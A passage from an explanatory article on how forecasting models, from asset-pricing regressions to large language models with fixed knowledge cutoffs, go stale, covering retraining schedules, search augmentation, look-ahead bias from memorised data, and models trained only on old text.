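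The evidence for flexible models is stronger for predicting individual shares than for timing the market, and there is more data to fit them. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, used nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016. A regression with three inputs had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.16%. An ordinary regression with over 900 inputs had an R² far below zero, while trees and neural networks reached between 0.33% and 0.40%. Adding layers improved the networks only up to three layers, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the small amount of data and the weak signal.

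The dispute is still open. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares large models that give some weight to every input with ones that use only a few inputs, both fitted to 180 months of data. The models that use every input had the higher Sharpe ratio at 1,000 coefficients per observation, but those that use only a few did better beyond that size. Such comparisons can rank models of a given size, but a modeler choosing a window also needs to know how long the relation between the inputs and returns will last.

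### Long histories in 2020

The 2020 pandemic gave investors a reason to distrust long histories of data. Michael Heldmann, who runs model-based equity funds, told Risk.net that models trained on long histories had failed "pretty spectacularly". The article, *Model misfires raise questions over training data*, describes investors as divided over how far back their training data should go.

We can't conclude from one manager's account that shorter histories would have done better, since no recent window contained a pandemic either. In the technology example, the length of the window made almost no difference in 2020. The Nasdaq beat the S&P 500 by an average of 4.6 percentage points a year over 1992–2019 and 4.4 points a year over 2015–2019. In 2020 it beat the S&P 500 by 27 points, so a forecast using either average was about 23 points too low.

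### Retraining on a schedule

Many organizations refit their models at fixed intervals, such as every month or year. Refitting uses only past outcomes, so it cannot anticipate a change, and its effect depends on how much old data the training window includes. Capponi and colleagues refitted every method monthly, yet the average R² ranged from −0.026 to 0.049. The large market-timing model was also refitted every month, and its returns still varied greatly between periods.

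Neither study compares different schedules. The technology example allows a small test of them, using yearly forecasts for 2001–2012.

| Retraining rule | Typical error, points |
|---|---|
| Never, keeping the 1992–2000 fit | 10.8 |
| Every three years, on all data so far | 10.4 |
| Every year, on all data so far | 10.6 |
| Every year, on the last five years | 11.0 |
| Every year, on the last three years | 16.4 |
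| No model, forecasting zero | 10.0 |

Retraining on all the data barely improved on never retraining, and doing it every year was no better than doing it every three years. Retraining on the last three years was much worse, because the forecast swung from +17 points for 2001 to −15 for 2003. With 12 forecasts, the differences between the other rules are too small to rank them.

Retraining is more useful when outcomes arrive quickly. By the formula at the start of this section, a model that receives 1,000 relevant outcomes a day can soon estimate a new relation precisely and needs little old data. A model of yearly returns gains one outcome a year, however often it is retrained.

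## Language models whose training data ends at a fixed date

A large language model learns to predict the next word in text by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. Developers then stop adjusting the weights and release the model. The training data contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff, which falls months or years before most people use the model.

Search supplies many of the missing facts, but models still answer many questions about recent events wrongly when given the right page. In tests on past events, by contrast, the training text may already contain the outcome. Any current model's training text describes the dot-com crash, so its choice of shares for December 1999 is not a forecast.

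### How a cutoff makes a model stale

A language model's answer depends on three things:

answer = f(question, supplied text, weights)

The cutoff date limits only what the model's weights encode. Some of the encoded facts go out of date, such as who runs a company or what its shares cost. Relationships between variables can also change, which is called concept shift. Like a stock model fitted to the boom, a language model whose training text ended in December 1999 might still treat a high price-to-sales ratio as a good sign.

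The model may also give a wrong date for its own data. It has no clock, so someone has to put today's date in the prompt. The official cutoff is only a rough guide. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, note that reported and effective cutoffs differ even for modern models. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, avoid the term "cutoff" because it often does not mark the date after which a model has no knowledge. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered.

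*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this lag. Its ChronoGPT-Instruct models are small chat models whose training text ends in successive years from 1999 to 2024. Each model completed a list of US presidents. For all five elections from 2000 on that brought in a new president, the model whose text ended in the election year gave the wrong name. Models with one more year of text gave the right name for 2000, 2016 and 2020, but the 2008 result took two more years of text.

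### How accuracy falls with distance from the cutoff

In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues showed that an early language model was worse at predicting text written longer after its training period. Later studies instead measure how accurately models answer questions.

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, tested language models on 31,510 questions generated from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024. Each is worded as if the event had not yet happened; one, for example, is about which streaming service will carry a certain film. Over the five years, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions, and the decline became more pronounced around their training cutoffs.

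Part of this fall comes from a change in the task. A model with a 2023 cutoff can answer a question about 2020 from memory but has to forecast the answer to one about 2024. The questions may also have become harder, because in late 2024 Dai and colleagues switched to newer language models to write them.

*NeoQA* (2025) describes a similar decline on 2,208 news quiz questions from June 2022 to September 2024. It attributes the decline mainly to stored knowledge becoming less useful, but says differences between the questions could also contribute.

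*Test of Time* (2025) found that whether a language model's measured performance declines after its training cutoff can depend on the format of the questions. It tested eight leading models over 26 months with questions that a language model had written from scientific papers, and found no decline after the cutoff. When the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions, a decline appeared. Rewording other questions with a language model, without changing the answers, could remove a decline that earlier work had reported. A single figure for how fast language models go stale would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing the type of question used.

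### What search repairs

A model with search sends queries to a search engine and adds the results to its prompt, a method called retrieval. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much retrieval helps on questions whose answers change quickly.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
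| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |

Search raised every model's score, though Gemma's barely rose. The percentages imply a set of 144 questions, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of seven or eight points. The scores are low partly because experts rewrote the hardest group of questions until leading models failed them.

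Hu and colleagues then looked for the cause of each failure by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

1. They checked whether the search had returned the information needed for the answer. If not, they judged whether the queries or the search engine was to blame.
2. They ran the model again with only the correct pages. A wrong answer meant that it had misread the evidence.
3. If it answered correctly, they added the other search results. A wrong answer now meant that those pages had misled it.

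Misleading pages were the main cause of failure. For a question about who has won the most Grammys for Album of the Year, a page from before February 2024 might list two sound engineers tied at four wins, which is out of date. A page from 2026 might name Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists but not among everyone eligible, so choosing the newest page would only replace one wrong answer with another. In two earlier benchmarks, nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct one, so a model could score well by always choosing the newest page.

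*HoH* (2025) found a related conflict in the search step, where methods that retrieved more relevant pages also tended to retrieve more outdated ones. The order of the pages strongly affected the answers.

These failures show that having the right facts is not enough, but they do not prove that outdated patterns of inference are the cause. A model with current training data could also confuse two similar records. Dai and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. Recent news articles improved their models' forecasts, but accuracy still declined over time. This is consistent with the models applying old patterns to new facts, but it could also happen if the later questions were harder or if the archive, drawn mainly from five news outlets, lacked the relevant articles. A cleaner test would give the same questions and pages to two models that differ only in their training cutoff.

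### Continued training on newer text

Developers can also update a model's weights by training it on newer text. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes this process for the ChronoGPT models. The researchers trained one model on text up to 1999, continued training it on text from 2000 to get the next model, and repeated this for every later year.

The updates added knowledge. In a test of how well the chat versions follow instructions, an automatic judge compared their answers with those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model of similar size. The judge chose the 1999 model's answer 12.6% of the time, the 2010 model's 16.2% and the 2024 model's 16.8%. Some of that gain may come from the amount of text rather than its date, since each model was trained on more text than the one before.

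The updates may also have erased knowledge. The models for 2010 to 2014 correctly named Barack Obama as the president who took office in 2009, but every model from 2015 to 2024 named George W. Bush. Repeated training on new text can weaken what a model learned earlier, much as exponential forgetting reduces the weight of old returns. Chat training may instead have pulled the answers back toward earlier presidents, because He and colleagues used only conversations that needed no knowledge from after 1999. Models this small also make many mistakes.

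### Current models have memorized the crash

Suppose someone asks a current model to choose shares as of December 1999 and it avoids technology. The choice could come from a careful reading of valuations or from the thousands of later articles about the crash in its training data. The second would be look-ahead bias, which is hard to remove because it is in the model's weights, even when the prompt contains only information from 1999.

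In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how much economic data GPT-4o could recall. The model's training data ends in October 2023. They gave it only a series name and a date, asked for the value, and compared its answers for January 1990 to September 2023 with those for October 2023 to February 2025.

| Series | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
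|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average, daily close | 0.53% | 13.01% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |

GPT-4o's daily values for the S&P 500 moved in the right direction 81% of the time before the cutoff and 46% of the time after it. When the prompt includes recent prices, direction is a better test than average error, because repeating the last closing level would also give a small error. Given the previous two closing levels, GPT-4o had an average error of 0.64% after the cutoff and got the direction right 54% of the time.

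When asked whether the S&P 500 or the technology-heavy Nasdaq had done better in a given month before its training cutoff, GPT-4o was right 82.9% of the time. Testing whether it could predict which index would do better in each month of the 1990s would therefore mostly measure its memory.

### Telling a model to ignore later information

Researchers often instruct a model with a phrase such as "use only data before 2010". Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4o to ignore everything after December 2010 and asking for US GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They put the instruction in the system message, which a developer sets for the whole conversation, in the user's message, or in both. The table covers the quarters from 2011 on, which the model was told to ignore. An answer counts as correct if it correctly places growth above or below 2.5%.

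| Place of the instruction | Answers | Refusals | Correct | Average error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 50 | 1 | 98.0% | 0.05 |
| User message only | 18 | 32 | 66.7% | 0.61 |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 69.2% | 0.59 |

When the instruction appeared only in the system message, GPT-4o answered 97.6% of questions correctly before the artificial cutoff and was just as accurate after it. After its real cutoff, its accuracy was 40%, based on only six quarters. An instruction in the user's message led to many refusals and larger errors.

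They also ran a test in which they told GPT-4o to ignore information from after 31 December 1999, almost the same date as in the dot-com example. The model still recalled the daily level of the S&P 500 more accurately for 2000–2008, with an average error of 0.67%, than for the 1990s, with an average error of 1.39%.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that larger errors would not show that an instruction had worked. A correct answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be either a genuine forecast or an imitation of what a forecaster of the time would have said. Because the outputs are the same either way, they cannot be used to determine what a model without the later data would have predicted. The same objection applies to retraining a model to forget, unless someone can verify that the information is gone from the weights.

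Hiding names and dates, another common precaution, does not always stop a model from recognising a company. After the researchers removed names, dates and numbers from the opening statements of company earnings calls, GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. For Apple, it gave the right quarter and year 93% of the time. It did worse with less prominent companies, identifying 31% of those in the smallest third by market value. It was also much less successful with single headlines, identifying 7.5% even among the largest companies. Memory does not always improve forecasts, however. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study in which hiding company names made forecasts from headlines more accurate within the training period, apparently because general knowledge about the companies was a distraction.

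Eliseev and Seleznev propose a way to test whether a model obeys a limit on the knowledge it may use, without asking it for memorized values. They give the model economic statistics and today's date, tell it to use no other knowledge from after a set date, and ask for a forecast. A second prompt keeps the statistics and the limit but moves today's date far into the future. If the model obeys the limit, the two sets of forecasts should match. None of the models they tested passed.

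A mismatch does not prove look-ahead bias, because a sensible forecaster might trust old rules less when told that decades have passed. But one example suggests such bias. Researchers told Kimi K2, a Chinese model, that it was May 2005 and instructed it to use no knowledge from after May 2002, apart from a few current statistics. It explained its forecast with lessons from the 1990s and predicted that the Federal Reserve's interest rate would rise from 3% to 5% by May 2006, which matched the actual rate that month.

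### Models trained only on old text

The most direct way to prevent look-ahead bias is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. The 1999 version of ChronoGPT-Instruct is the closest available match to the dot-com example. Its developers, He and colleagues, discarded any training document dated after 1999 and used another language model to screen out practice conversations containing later knowledge. When tested on the names of presidents, their yearly models together gave 67 correct names out of 83 for dates within their training periods and none for later dates.

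These models are much weaker than current ones. The base model was trained on 70 billion tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 2.2 trillion for the Qwen model that usually beat it. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents another family with yearly cutoffs and compares it with PIT, a series with four billion parameters (adjustable weights). If the 1999 model recommended technology shares, the cause could be boom-era text in its training data or poor reasoning.

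He and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower limit on what a model can predict. They used several models to trade on company news from 2007 to 2023. The portfolio based on ChronoGPT-Instruct had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.76 for one based on a larger model that could have look-ahead bias. They conclude that at least 54% of the larger model's apparent predictive power was genuine. The rest could come from leaked information or from that model's greater ability.

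Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, has a much earlier cutoff. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes how it was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text. Talkie did worse than the twin on tests of knowledge, but the gap roughly halved when they left out questions that made no sense from the perspective of 1930.

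To measure how well Talkie anticipates later events, Levine and colleagues gave it short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and calculated how improbable it found the wording:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / length in bytes

If a model assigns a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the score is 1.2 bits per byte. Talkie's scores rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for their model, TypewriterLM, whose training data ends in 1913. The scores of a modern model stayed flat.

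Researchers can also use a model like Talkie to test whether a skill depends on having seen examples in training. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few sample programs in Python, a programming language created about 60 years after the models' cutoff, and asked them to write new ones. The models solved only very simple problems, mostly with one-line programs or small changes to the samples. In one case, Talkie changed a plus sign to a minus in a function that encodes messages, which turned it into one that decodes them.

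The cutoff affects which style of English a model handles best, as well as which facts it knows. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday multiple-choice questions in the prose of the 1800s, the accuracy of TypewriterLM, which was trained on old text, rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A comparison in modern English therefore understates the ability of a model trained on old text.

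Keeping later text out of training data is difficult. Talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the division of Germany, probably because some documents carried wrong dates or modern introductions. TypewriterLM could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that leak to a journal that the library catalog had dated by its first volume. They also tested models for leaks by asking about 1,744 events. Talkie showed knowledge of 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. Like any memory test, this gives only a lower limit on leakage, and it reveals little about a model that recalls few events from before its cutoff.

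Talkie cannot test the dot-com example, because its training text contains nothing about the companies, the Internet or modern accounts. Researchers could use it for a similar question about its own time. Its text ends 14 months after the crash of October 1929 and about a year and a half before the market reached its low, much as the 1992–2000 window ends partway through the dot-com crash. But its traces of later history would make a good forecast hard to trust. Even a model without these traces would give only one result for each crash, and researchers choose which crashes to study with hindsight.

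### Sequences that change midway

A model can also adapt to information in its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If the prompt contains a series of returns that begins in one regime and ends in another, the model should rely less on the older part.

In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on sequences of 30 pairs of inputs and outcomes. One linear rule produced the outcomes up to a change point, and another did so afterwards. In training, the change came at a random point between the 10th and 20th pairs. In the test, it always came after the 12th, and the researchers averaged the errors over 5,000 sequences.

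They also proved that a transformer can do the necessary calculation. In a simplified version, the network keeps running totals and subtracts one from another to isolate the data after each possible change. Suppose the outcomes are 2, 2, 2, −1 and −1, with running totals of 2, 4, 6, 5 and 4. If the change came after the third outcome, the new average is (4 − 6) / 2 = −1. If it came after the second, the average is (4 − 4) / 3 = 0. The network then averages these results, weighting each by the probability of its change point. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, the forecast is −0.9. Bayesian online changepoint detection works in much the same way, but the network learns the procedure from examples.

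The trained networks nearly matched the best possible forecasts. Networks that were not given the date of the change made very large errors on the first new outcome and took several more outcomes to recover. A network given the date immediately after the change recovered after one bad forecast, and one given the date in advance avoided the very large error.

In another version, the new rule was almost the exact opposite of the old one, so the best forecast reversed the old relation instead of discarding it. The network learned to do this only because its training had included many sequences with the same kind of reversal.

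The main reason for caution is how the networks were trained. Every training sequence contained exactly one change within a known range, so the networks learned to allow for it, and even made more cautious forecasts beforehand. An ordinary chat model has not been trained this way, and Dudley and colleagues did not test one. Their proof covers only linear rules with a single change, and it shows that suitable weights exist without showing that training will find them.

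Adding the timing of known events to the inputs of an existing forecasting model for tables of data also improved its forecasts. For infectious diseases in Thailand, including the dates of policy changes reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before a change. Including the number of days to the nearest Federal Reserve interest-rate announcement improved next-day forecasts of the S&P 500. The Federal Reserve publishes the dates of those announcements in advance, whereas the end of a boom has no scheduled date.
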